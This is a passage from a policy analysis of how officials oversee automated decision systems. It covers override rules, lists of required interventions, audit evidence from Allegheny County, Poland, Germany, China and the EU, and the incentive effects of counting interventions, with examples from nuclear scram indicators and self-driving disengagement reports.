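The best field evidence on officials who needed approval to disagree with an automated system comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on its child-welfare hotline decide whether to send someone to investigate a call ("screen in" the call). In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20 using records of past welfare contact, criminal justice, behavioural health and other public services. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or more,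 the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". Staff then needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

The tool then malfunctioned. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, which distorted the scores shown to staff. Most scores were still equal or close to the correct figure, but some were well off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, leaving 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

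Staff screened out 34% of the cases that carried the mandatory screen-in label, and 43% of those that carried it by mistake, even though each departure from the tool needed a supervisor's approval. They also noticed scores that were too low. Of the cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% when the score should have been higher and about 30% otherwise.

Investigators later offered services to more than half of the families in the first group, compared with 15% in the second. This suggests that staff had picked out families with real needs, though it isn't proof, because the investigators were also making judgements.

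The effect of the approval rule is less clear. Before the tool arrived, staff screened in 58% of the cases that would have earned the mandatory label, and afterwards they screened in 71%. The overall share of calls they screened in stayed at around 45%, so they had moved investigations towards high-scoring cases. The rule may have contributed to this shift. But when the database fault hid the label from a case that should have had it, staff screened the case in about as often as when they could see the label, even though they needed no approval to close it. This comparison gives little support to the idea that the approval rule drove decisions, though the fault did not affect cases at random.

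De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still see the original records, including the data the tool had misread, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. In signal detection terms, staff had the sensitivity to tell a wrong score from a right one. An approval rule does less damage when people have strong evidence to show a supervisor. Officials who have only worked with the tool might not do as well.

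The rule also favored investigation, which is defensible. Staff needed approval to leave a high-scoring child uninvestigated, but not to investigate a low-scoring one.

### Poland's jobseekers

Polish job centres used an automated system between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into profiles. According to GISWatch, a review of digital rights around the world, the system scored each answer or personal detail from 0 to 8, and the resulting profile determined what help a person could apply for. The system was supposed to be advisory, and clerks could refuse its result. But the labour ministry also wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions, which gave clerks a reason not to refuse.

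AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics showing that clerks overrode the system's result in just under 1 case in 100. The main reason was that they had too little time to examine each case closely. They also worried about getting into trouble with their superiors if anyone later questioned a decision.

Good profiles are unlikely to fully explain the low override rate, given the clerks' own reasons and the research of Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska, who studied the system with several methods. Her evidence shows that frontline staff relied on the algorithm too much, according to a notice for *Human in the loop*, a seminar at the Austrian Academy of Sciences.

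Staff in Allegheny overrode the system in about a third of the cases where doing so required a supervisor's approval, while the Polish clerks overrode almost nothing. The two systems did different jobs, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a formal hurdle evidently doesn't always stop officials who have good information and the time to use it. When officials lack time, a vague expectation that a supervisor might ask questions later may be enough to stop them. Abolishing the override form will therefore change less than an agency expects if officials still expect those questions.

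### Typing the right answer

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, isolated the effect of the extra work by randomly assigning it to half of 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so that they could plant errors. All participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and those assigned the extra work also had to type the correct value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect.

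Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, because the first three were used for a separate test. Four of those seven contained a wrong figure. People who had to type the right value made fewer corrections, so they missed more errors but also changed fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028), but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference to the results.

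Beck and colleagues treat the result mainly as a warning, because a small amount of typing was enough to make people let errors through. They suggest having one group judge whether an output is wrong and another correct it. At a benefits agency, the official could mark a payment as doubtful and leave a colleague to recalculate it.

The figures also support a more favourable reading. More than half of the outputs were wrong, so accuracy could hold steady only if the rate of wrongful overrides fell by more than the rate of missed errors rose. At the benefits agency, 97% of outputs are correct, so the same changes in the two rates would prevent far more wrongful overrides than they would add missed errors. Total harm would fall even if a missed error counted for 10 and a wrongful override for 3. But officials who work with accurate software probably have a lower rate of wrongful overrides to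 begin with, so they have less to gain.

### Is some friction useful?

If most overrides are mistaken, making them a little harder could improve decisions. The recruiters and bankers in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment would have earned more by always following the AI than they did by choosing for themselves. Agarwal and colleagues traced much of their fact-checkers' neglect of AI predictions to overconfidence in their own information. Someone who trusts a hunch too much might drop it if she had to write it down.

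Whether friction helps depends on the official's threshold before it was added. The table shows the effect of introducing a form that costs the official 2 units for each override. It uses the earlier model with 10,000 claims, 300 of them wrong, and officials with a sensitivity of 2. The social cost excludes the time spent on the forms.

| Her own cost of a wrongful override : a missed error | Threshold | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Social cost |
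|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 : 1, no form | 91% | 9 | 0 | 2,910 |
| 10 : 1, with form | never overrides | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 3 : 10, no form | 23% | 134 | 158 | 2,134 |
| 3 : 10, with form | 38% | 92 | 60 | 2,257 |
| 1 : 20, no form | 5% | 233 | 1,042 | 3,796 |
| 1 : 20, with form | 14% | 169 | 317 | 2,264 |

The form removes 40% of the social cost when the official is frightened of missing an error. It does modest harm when the official already had the right threshold, and an official who was deferring passively now stops overriding altogether. An agency may therefore be right to introduce such a form after a scandal, but wrong to keep it a few years later when officials have relaxed.

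The form discourages the official with the right penalties from acting on weaker evidence, some of which is worth acting on. Because 61% of her overrides are correct with the form and 46% without it, managers who looked only at overrides could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had improved her judgement.

Friction does the least damage when bad overrides are harder to justify than good ones. Someone who has found the correct emissions figure in the table can type it quickly, but someone who merely dislikes the AI's answer will find it awkward to supply one. Similarly, an agency could ask an official who overrides the software to attach the document that contradicts it, which takes seconds if she has the employer's letter in front of her. Requiring a supervisor's signature delays good and bad overrides equally, and the wait may depend mostly on how busy the supervisor is.

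One weakness of this test is that some sound overrides rest on a missing document or on several small signs taken together. An official who suspects undocumented hardship, for example, has little evidence to attach.

The agency can also make overrides harder where a mistaken one would do the most harm, roughly as Allegheny did. In the earlier example, an official should be 77% sure that the software is wrong before she turns a recommended grant into a refusal, but only 23% sure before she turns a recommended refusal into a grant. Requiring approval only for overrides that leave a claimant worse off would reflect that difference, whereas requiring it for every override would make both kinds equally hard.

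### Reasons for both choices, for a sample, or for neither

The simplest way to remove the bias towards agreement is to require the official to give reasons whichever way she decides. Then k appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so her threshold returns to 23%. The table compares the options for 10,000 claims. It again assumes proportionate penalties and a sensitivity of 2, and it also assumes that each statement of reasons takes the official five minutes and places a burden of 2 units on her.

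| Who must give reasons | Threshold | Statements written | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | 38% | 152 | 13 |
| Every decision | 23% | 10,000 | 833 |
| A random 5% of all decisions | 23% | 500 | 42 |
| Nobody | 23% | 0 | 0 |

Requiring reasons for every decision takes a lot of time that officials would otherwise spend reading files, and it may not make agreeing and disagreeing equally burdensome. "I agree with the recommendation" takes a few seconds to write, and an official with hundreds of files will soon be pasting it in. If the burden of agreeing is 0.5 and the burden of disagreeing is still 2, her threshold is 35%, and the agency has gained very little from the 833 hours.

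The agency also cannot assume that writing reasons improves decisions. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017) reports the finding stated in its title. It also cites earlier research in which people who had to justify their process used more information, but considered irrelevant information more often.

Asking nobody for reasons adds no work and leaves the threshold where it is, whether well or badly placed. However, the agency gives up its best source of information about where the software goes wrong. It may still have to explain refusals to claimants, whether or not the official agreed with the software.

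Asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions keeps most of the advantages. The official is as likely to have to explain an acceptance as an override, so she gains nothing by agreeing with the system. The agency should tell officials about the sample before they decide, when Tetlock thinks accountability can still improve the decision. It should select the files only afterward, so that officials can't take more care with those files than with the rest. Picking the reviewer at random, perhaps from another office, would make it harder for the official to guess what the reviewer wants to hear.

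The drawback is that a 5% sample would contain too few overrides to show much about why the official disagrees with the software. With the right threshold, she overrides about 292 of the 10,000 claims, and the sample would include about 15 of them. The agency could ask for reasons on half of all overrides and 5% of acceptances. The expected burden of disagreeing would then be 0.9 units greater than that of agreeing, and her threshold would rise to 30%. She would override about 213 claims instead of 292, and the agency would have her reasons for about 107 of them.

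## Lists of situations in which an official must intervene

Reviewing a sample of decisions reveals mistakes only after officials have made them. That is too late for some decisions, such as refusing a claim from a family facing eviction, and an agency often knows in advance which ones these are. It can put them on a negative list, a list of situations in which failing to intervene is a breach of duty. An official who lets a listed decision through unchecked has committed a breach even if the software was right.

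Unlike a list of required interventions, a ban on automation forbids an agency to let software decide certain matters at all. Zhang Qingbo (2025), in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*, an article on the legal risks of digital regulation in China, would ban automating decisions to detain people and decisions that call for discretion. Zhang also wants agencies to regularly publish a list of the decisions they automate, with reasons for each. That list would inform the public, but it wouldn't specify when an official must intervene in a case.

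A general duty of care applies to every file. German tax authorities, for example, must investigate the facts and consider all relevant circumstances, including those that favour the taxpayer (research service of the Bundestag, 2026). But an official finds out whether she met such a duty only when someone judges her work afterwards.

A negative list also avoids part of the problem with paying for accuracy. The agency can see whether a claim was on the list and whether the official acted, so her incentive to act doesn't shrink as the software improves. If the penalty for ignoring a listed claim is equivalent to 2 units of work and holding it takes 1, she will hold it whether the software is wrong in one claim in ten or one in a thousand. But the agency sees only that she held the claim, so she still needs another reason to read it carefully.

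### The parts of an entry

Suppose an agency requires officials to intervene when the income declared in a claim conflicts with the tax record. Its list entry for this situation needs a trigger that anyone can observe, an act the official must perform, a time limit, a record, and a named person who may waive the duty.

"Suspicious claims" would be a poor trigger because two officials would disagree about which claims it covered. A trigger also has to pick out enough errors to be worth the delay. In the earlier example, a hold that costs 1 unit and always reveals the right answer is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10%. The software gets 3% of claims wrong, so the trigger must be at least 3.6 times as common among wrong outputs as among correct ones. The income conflict easily meets this threshold because it appears in 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. A missing signature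 does not meet it because it is only twice as common among wrong outputs.

A list should usually require the official to hold an output rather than override it. Among 10,000 claims, the income conflict appears in 180 wrong outputs and 485 correct ones. Holding all 665 would prevent 1,800 units of harm and cause 665, a net gain of 1,135. Overriding them all would prevent the same harm but cause 1,455 units by reversing the 485 correct outputs, a net gain of only 345.

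The time limit follows from the same figures. About 27% of these claims are wrong, so overriding one immediately does an expected 2.2 units of harm. If each week of waiting does 1 unit, a check that takes longer than about 15 days does more harm than an immediate override.

The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, recommends logging what reviewers considered and what they did to challenge or override a decision. The agency should also log the held claims in which the software was right. Without those records, it can't tell whether the trigger still works or how quickly officials act on it.

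A team leader with a backlog to clear is a bad choice to grant waivers. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments that want an exception from the federal rules on automated decisions need approval from a senior official and their chief information officer, and must then apply to a government-wide review board. This process is far too slow for a single claim, but it would suit a request to suspend a whole entry on the list.

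### Rules that reserve the final decision for a human

Canadian departments must assess each automated system and assign it one of four levels based on the harm it could do. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, systems at Levels I and II could issue decisions without direct human involvement, because their effects were likely to be reversible and short-lived. At Levels III and IV, where the effects could be difficult or impossible to reverse, a human had to make the final decision. The Directive covers software that recommends granting or refusing benefits, even if an officer makes the decision.

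The requirement here depends on the system's level, so it applies to every claim alike. If the benefits software were at Level III, officials would have to decide all 10,000 claims, including the 9,700 it gets right, and clicking "accept" on a claim would count as deciding it. In November 2024, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* proposed that, for systems at these levels, humans should review outputs for accuracy and appropriateness, and departments should document overrides and use them to find problems. The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as strengthening senior-level accountability and improving testing and monitoring.

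Some US states more narrowly require a person to intervene only when a decision would go against the patient. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny, delay or change treatment on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Health insurers may still approve treatment automatically. A similar Arizona law, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial personally and exercise independent judgement. Requiring review only of refusals would also suit a benefits agency where wrongful refusals do more harm than wrongful grants.

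A clinician can sign without reading. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected under an automated process, an account that Cigna disputed. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old way of dividing work into what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they respond to worries about an algorithm by adding a human and assume that the human's strengths will make up for the machine's weaknesses.

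### Germany's randomly selected tax returns

Germany's Fiscal Code comes closer to a negative list for individual cases. A program searches each tax return for risks, and if it finds none, the tax office can issue the assessment without an official seeing the return. If it finds a risk, the responsible official must check the case manually, as *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* explains. To help catch errors the program doesn't look for, section 88(5) of the Code also requires that officials be able to select other cases for a full check and that the system pick a sufficient number at random. A taxpayer can also bring in an official by writing in a field of the return meant for matters that need individual attention.

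The randomly selected cases show what officials do when a rule specifies exactly when they must intervene but is vague about what they must do. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, the audit office of one German state, examined 488 tax assessments that the system had selected at random. The law required officials to check each one comprehensively, not just the points the program had flagged. The auditors found defects in 293 of them (60%), which had left the tax too low by more than €175,000 in total. They saw no difference in breadth or depth between these checks and those of ordinary flagged cases. Officials had taken steps to establish the facts in only one case out of five, and had accepted even doubtful commuting distances.

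Auditors in Bavaria and Berlin had reported similar findings. One likely reason is that nobody had defined a comprehensive check. National guidance called only for a deeper examination, and the state's tax administration told officials to be thorough and to judge how far to go based on the circumstances of the case. The audit office wanted explicit instructions to ignore minimum amounts, request the necessary documents, stop accepting statements merely because they were plausible, and record the reasoning. It also suggested that section heads sign off on the randomly selected cases.

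The tax administration replied that officials had handled most of the audited cases before receiving training, and that they had since changed more returns. The increase is weak evidence of better checking, because officials can also change returns that were correct. Workload may matter as much as the wording. The state's tax offices make more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so even checking a random 2% of them, as they do now, requires about 26,000 full checks.

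The poor checks also made the program's risk rules harder to evaluate. National and state working groups judge those rules mostly by the random cases. If officials overlook errors in those cases, the groups will underestimate how much the program misses.

### Two checkers and the duty to suspend

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a more specific requirement for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces on a street camera. Under the European Commission's current text, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it is deemed disproportionate. The exception covers some of the uses in which a false match could do the most damage.

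"Separately" is the important word, because two officials who share the credit may each leave the work to the other. Take the earlier model, in which one official puts in an effort of 0.5 and catches half the errors. Now let two officials check every output, and pay each of them the same reward as before whenever the final decision is correct. Each chooses an effort of

e = pR × (1 − e′)

where p is the error rate, R is the reward and e′ is her colleague's effort. With pR at 0.5, both settle on an effort of one third. Together they catch 56% of errors, barely more than one official alone. If the agency instead judged each on her own findings, perhaps with seeded errors, each would put in 0.5 and together they would catch 75%.

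The Act also makes organisations stop using a system in some circumstances. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires an organisation to suspend a system, and to inform the supplier and the regulator without undue delay, if it has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. That phrase leaves plenty of room for argument. By contrast, a public authority may not use a high-risk system that it finds missing from the EU's database, where such systems must be registered.

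One rule in Article 26 has every part of a good list entry. Police who use a high-risk system to search recorded footage for a particular suspect must request permission beforehand or within 48 hours, either from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They must record each use in the police file. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data. The legislature also decided when to waive the rule, which doesn't apply to the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence.

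Like the Act's other oversight rules, these duties do not bind agencies yet. The duty to suspend falls on the organisation, so a benefits agency would still have to decide which official suspends the system and on what evidence.

### Automated policing in China

An official can't reasonably be held responsible for failing to intervene if the system doesn't allow it. *自动化行政中的人工干预机制* (Shi Lidong, 2022), a study of human intervention in Chinese policing, collects court cases in which officers could not correct plainly wrong results. In Zhuhai, local law set a fine of 200 to 500 yuan for failing to clear a vehicle from the road after an accident. The provincial platform fixed the fine at 500 yuan, and officers could issue penalties only through the platform, so every driver paid the maximum.

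In another case, police in Zhaotong wrongly recorded a woman as a drug user after someone else used her identity. The local bureau deleted its entry and gave her a certificate, but the information had already spread to other police systems. She was refused a residence permit and lost her driving licence. The bureau asked its superiors three times to delete the remaining records, without success. In one Shenzhen district, the local police had built only 10 of the 70 systems their officers used.

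Shi proposes that a human should take over when the person affected objects to automated handling, when the equipment fails, or when an official considers it necessary. The first two would work as entries on a negative list. The third leaves the decision to the official's judgement, so a breach would be hard to prove.

The proposal pairs these triggers with rules on authority and liability. An official's decision would take precedence over the system's, and the official would have to enter it promptly and make sure that every linked system received the correction. Officials would get more authority to change results, with logs and reports to a higher office as a check on misuse. The body that built or ran the system would be liable for harm caused by the system alone, while the local agency would be liable if the system worked but a local official misused it.

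Officials can treat even a clear legal duty to intervene as a formality. Since 2021, Chinese law has required a human to review evidence from surveillance equipment before an agency relies on it for a penalty. Shi cites research showing that traffic police still depend heavily on the equipment and often ignore drivers' explanations or review them only superficially.

### What officials gain from a list

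The main advantage of a list is that an official knows beforehand what she must not miss. The Polish job-centre clerks who feared later questions had no such guidance. An official with a list can also act faster, because she doesn't have to decide whether her suspicion is strong enough or persuade a supervisor. She would have to explain letting a listed claim through, rather than stopping it as under the approval rules in the last section.

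A list may also make an official less afraid of deciding the claims it doesn't cover, particularly if the agency protects reasonable decisions on those claims. Kentucky's judges released more defendants once the law recommended it, which suggests that a formal instruction can make an act feel safer, but nobody has shown that listing some duties makes officials less afraid of decisions outside the list.

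### Attention outside the list

Officials may treat everything that isn't on the list as safe. The income conflict covers 180 of the software's 300 errors, so an official who checks only those claims will miss the other 120. With a narrower list, she could do worse than she did without one. Suppose she used to catch half of all errors and the new list covers 30% of them. Even if she catches every listed error, she must find at least 29% of the others to match her old record.

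The German random cases suggest that the danger is real. Tax officials normally have instructions to deal only with the points the program flags, and they seem to have kept working that way when the law required more. Training, time pressure and habit could also explain this. The students who searched seeded images narrowed their attention in a similar way.

The usual way to cover errors outside the list is to add a residual duty to act on obvious ones. "Obvious" should be defined narrowly, for example as what an official who opened the file would notice without further enquiry. If the duty covered every error she might have discovered, it would again be a general duty of care, and she would have as much to fear as she did without the list. Random full checks support the residual duty by showing what officials overlook outside the list, provided the checks follow specified steps.

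### Outdated entries

A software update can make a trigger on the list useless. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) gives a similar warning about training, which can become obsolete when a system's logic changes. If the supplier updated the benefits software to resolve income conflicts itself, those conflicts might then appear in 5% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. Officials would hold 500 claims to find 15 errors, and the trigger would cost 500 units to prevent 150.

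Entries should therefore expire. The agency could let each one lapse after a year unless its records show that at least 10% of the held claims were wrong, which is the break-even rate for a hold. It should also review the list whenever the software changes substantially. Canada's guide counts better analytical capabilities and a new group of clients, for example, as such changes, but not security patches or routine maintenance.

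Claimants may also learn to avoid a published trigger. Germany keeps the technical details of its tax filter secret for this reason. A benefits agency could publish the kinds of situation on its list but not the exact amounts, though its officials must know them.

### Too many alerts

Hospitals have years of experience with lists that grow too long. Their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many dismissals were sensible because the warning didn't matter for that patient, so the figures don't measure neglect.

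*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker et al., 2017) comes closer to measuring the effect of volume. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same patient visit. The study was observational, and patients who prompt many reminders probably differ from other patients.

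A benefits agency would face the same problem if it listed missing signatures as well as income conflicts. Suppose signatures are missing from 40% of wrong outputs and 20% of correct ones, independently of any income conflict. The number of listed claims rises from 665 to 2,556, but the number of errors among them rises only from 180 to 228. If the extra volume leads officials to check fewer than 79% of the listed claims properly, they will catch fewer errors than if they had checked all of the shorter list properly.

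If the agency caps listed claims at 1,200 in every 10,000, anyone who wants to add an entry after a scandal has to say which one should go. Ranking the entries by severity may help too. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals, only one of which displayed its alerts differently according to severity. Clinicians at that hospital complied with all of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other. The comparison overstates the effect of ranking, because the most severe alerts at the hospital with ranked alerts blocked the prescription outright.

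### When a list beats discretion

Legal theorists distinguish rules, whose content is settled in advance, from standards, whose content someone works out when applying them to a case. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive carefully is a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) argued that rules usually cost more to create and standards cost more to apply. Rules therefore make more sense for situations that arise often.

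Suppose an official takes ten minutes to decide whether an income conflict justifies a hold, and the agency spends 40 hours a year drafting and revising a list entry so that she doesn't have to. The entry saves time overall if there are more than 240 such claims a year. An office with 665 would save about 111 hours of deliberation, or about 71 after subtracting the time spent on the entry.

A rare situation can still deserve an entry if a mistake would be very harmful. An official may see only one refusal a year that would lead to an eviction, which is too few to develop good judgement about them. If a missed error has a harm of 100, a hold is worthwhile at a 1% chance of error, and with the entry she doesn't have to estimate such a small probability.

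Discretion is better when the relevant facts are hard to describe in advance. Undocumented hardship may show up as an odd gap in a bank statement or a phrase in a letter, and a trigger broad enough to catch it would also catch thousands of other claims. Rigid rules also work badly in exceptional cases. Shi describes a car that the Shanghai traffic system marked for scrapping because it had missed three inspection periods. Its owner couldn't take it for inspection because someone else was unlawfully keeping it.

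An agency can use a rule to decide which claims the official must hold, and let her decide what to do with them. In the income example, the rule selects 485 correct outputs as well as 180 errors. That is tolerable only because she can release a claim when the software turns out to be right.

### Five entries for the benefits agency

A short list for the agency might look like this.

| Trigger | Required act | Time limit | Record | Who may waive it |
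|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declared income and the tax record differ by more than 10% | Hold the claim and obtain a document that explains the difference | 14 days | Both figures, the document and the result | A senior official from another team, for one claim at a time |
| 2. The software recommends refusal and the file contains an eviction notice | Hold the refusal and have two officials check it separately | Hold the same day, decide within two working days | The notice and each official's findings | Nobody |
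| 3. The claimant disputes a fact the software used, or asks for a human decision | Take over the decision and correct any wrong fact in every linked system | Five working days | The objection, the correction and the systems updated | The claimant, by withdrawing the request |
| 4. A data source failed or returned blanks when the software ran | Stop all affected decisions and tell the system's operator | One hour after discovery | The source, the time and the claims affected | The head of operations, in writing |
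| 5. The claim is in a random 2% sample | Hold the claim and check a fixed set of documents before looking at the recommendation | Ten working days | Each document checked and the result | Nobody |

If the second and third entries cover 50 and 150 claims in every 10,000, the list will produce about 1,065 holds, not counting system failures. That is under the cap of 1,200 and leaves a little room for another entry. At 20 minutes each, the holds would take 355 hours.

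A claim just outside each trigger shows where the wording might fail. Under the first entry, the official has no duty to hold a claim if the declared income differs from the tax record by 9%, although the software is probably about as likely to be wrong as at 11%. Lowering the limit to 8% would create the same problem for claims just below 8%. The official can still hold the claim if something else in the file looks wrong, and the random sample will eventually show whether claims just under the limit contain many errors.

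The second entry fails its test. A claimant writes that her landlord wants her out by Friday, but she doesn't enclose a formal notice. She could lose her home just as easily as someone who enclosed one, so the agency should extend the trigger to any statement that the claimant is about to lose her home. This will catch some exaggerated claims, but the agency can accept them because each hold counts as 1 against a possible harm of 100.

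For the third, suppose a neighbour calls to say that the tax record belongs to another person with the same name. The neighbour has no authority to act for the claimant, so the call doesn't meet the trigger. But if the date of birth on the tax record differs from the one on the claim form, any official who opened the file would see it, so the residual duty applies and the official must hold the claim.

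The fourth entry would catch a fault like the one in Allegheny County only if the system identified the zeros as missing data. It wouldn't catch a tax database that supplied last year's figures. An official reading a single file may be unable to tell that the figures are old, so neither the entry nor the residual duty should make her responsible for the error. The system's operator is much better placed to detect it. An official who notices the same outdated figure in several files should still be free to escalate them.

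The fifth entry selects 200 of every 10,000 claims at random, so a selected claim may be no more likely to be wrong than the one next to it. At an error rate of 3%, only about six of the 200 will contain errors. The entry is mainly useful for showing how often the software goes wrong in claims that no other entry covers. A sample of 200 is large enough to distinguish an error rate of 3% from one of 10%, but too small to distinguish it reliably from 4%.

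## What happens when interventions themselves are counted

Every entry on the agency's list produces a record, so managers will soon know how often each official intervenes and may want to include that number in her appraisal. The number takes almost no work to collect because the computer system already logs each intervention. It is available the same day, whereas an appeal can take months to show whether a decision was right. It also lets managers compare all officials on one scale without working out which outputs were wrong.

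That last convenience is also the weakness, since Teams C and D had the same override rate and only one did any good. A count can still be informative as long as no rewards or penalties depend on it. Suppose an update raises the software's error rate from 3% to 6%, and the official, who has a sensitivity of 2 and the right penalties, doesn't notice the change. She keeps overriding whatever looks suspicious enough, and her overrides in 10,000 claims rise from 292 to about 421. A manager who sees that rise has good reason to examine the software.

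Now suppose the manager has told her that a good official overrides no more than 300 claims. She lets through about 120 doubtful outputs that she would otherwise have overridden, so the count stays at 300 and the manager learns nothing about the update. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

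If only overrides count, she could also keep the number down by intervening in other ways, such as asking the claimant to resubmit the form in the hope that the software decides differently, or passing the file to a colleague. This would make her record look better but leave claimants waiting longer.

### Manual shutdowns at nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has faced this problem since 2000, when it began scoring power plants partly on how often their reactors scram. A scram is a rapid shutdown. The plant's protection system can trigger one automatically, or operators can trigger one by hand when they see trouble coming. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) defines the score as

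unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 / hours critical in the same period

where a reactor is critical while it sustains a chain reaction, and 7,000 hours is about a year of running at 80% capacity. Manual and automatic scrams both count. A plant with a score above 3 leaves the green band for the white one, where the NRC may increase its oversight. Above 6 the NRC takes specific action, and above 25 it considers the loss of safety margin unacceptable. It set the first limit to pick out plants that were unusual for the industry and based the other two on estimates of the risk of damage to the reactor core.

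The score should show how often something goes wrong at a plant, but operators' decisions can also change it. NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) reports that some industry representatives warned that counting manual scrams could send operators the wrong message. An operator who wanted to protect the plant's score might hold back from a necessary scram.

The strength of this incentive depends on which scrams are counted. Suppose a needless shutdown causes a loss of 3, failing to shut down in time causes a loss of 10, and each counted scram adds a penalty of 2 for the plant. Suppose also that if the operator wrongly waits, the protection system shuts the reactor down anyway. The table shows how likely real trouble must seem to her before shutting down is her better choice.

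| Scrams that count | Threshold for a manual scram |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Manual only | 38% |
| Manual and automatic | 33% |
| Automatic only | 20% |

Operators have less reason to avoid a manual scram (an emergency reactor shutdown) when the plant's score counts both manual and automatic scrams than when it counts only manual ones. If both count, waiting protects the score only if the reactor recovers by itself. If only automatic scrams counted, operators would have an incentive to scram manually, because an operator who expected an automatic scram could press the button first and keep the event off the record.

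The consequences of one more scram also vary during the year. A reactor that has been critical for 7,000 hours or more keeps its green rating with three scrams and drops to white with the fourth, so operators have the most reason to hesitate after the third.

The industry proposed a replacement that counted every unplanned shutdown completed within 15 minutes, by whatever means. NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002) reports that the 13 volunteer plants that tested it for six months from October 2000 reported the same eight scrams under both indicators. NRC staff then reviewed the 92 scrams the whole industry had reported in 2000, before the pilot, and found 13 that plants would probably not have reported under the new definition. A simple clarification would have captured six of them, but a working group of NRC and industry staff found no simple and effective wording for the other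 seven.

The staff were wise to look back, because eight scrams are too few to reveal a gap of this size. A replacement that misses 13 scrams in 92 would still have about a 30% chance of catching all eight.

The NRC kept the original indicator, concluding that the replacement would not remove the concern about hesitation and would probably make unintended consequences more likely. That seems right, because a manual scram takes far less than 15 minutes and would still have counted against the plant, while an operator could have avoided the count by stretching the shutdown to 20 minutes.

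The NRC kept assessing the plants by the old indicator during the pilot, so operators' incentives did not change and the pilot could not have shown whether they hesitated less. It showed only how well plants could report under the new definition.

It is unclear whether any operator ever hesitated. Neither the account of the industry's warning nor the evaluation of the pilot cites a case. The NRC wrote of consequences that "might be postulated", and its current technical basis still attributes the concern to industry representatives. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because a hesitation that didn't end in a scram would not appear in scram reports. One that ended in an automatic scram would be easier to find, since NRC inspectors follow up every unplanned scram.

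The industry now relies on the indicator it once criticised, which counts every unplanned scram, manual or automatic. Riti (2026), in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, sets out a proposal by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, to abolish a second indicator that counts only scrams with complications, such as a loss of the main water supply to the reactor or steam generators. Plants have found this second indicator hard to apply, and it accounted for four of the eight questions about indicators that they had sent to the NRC since 2022. Riti argues that the NRC can do without it, partly because the main indicator already counts these scrams. The paper mentions the old worry about operators' decisions only as history.

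### Safety drivers in California

California collected a much broader count from companies testing self-driving cars. During most tests, a safety driver sits in the car as the overseer and takes over when necessary. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies to report these takeovers, known as disengagements, every year. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the rule covered any deactivation of the autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones.

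Companies also reported their mileage, so anyone could rank them by miles per disengagement. The California DMV warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but such a warning does little to stop comparisons once the figures are public.

In *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop*, Brad Templeton (2019) argued that the state was measuring the quality of prototypes when it should have been measuring the safety of the testing. He also thought the reports pushed companies towards practices that might be unsafe. He doesn't specify which, but the most likely one is discouraging cautious takeovers. If a driver takes the wheel because a cyclist ahead wobbles, the company has another disengagement to report, but if she waits, the car will probably handle the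 situation and there will be nothing to report. A company that cares about its ranking may therefore teach its drivers to wait, or do more of its testing on easy roads.

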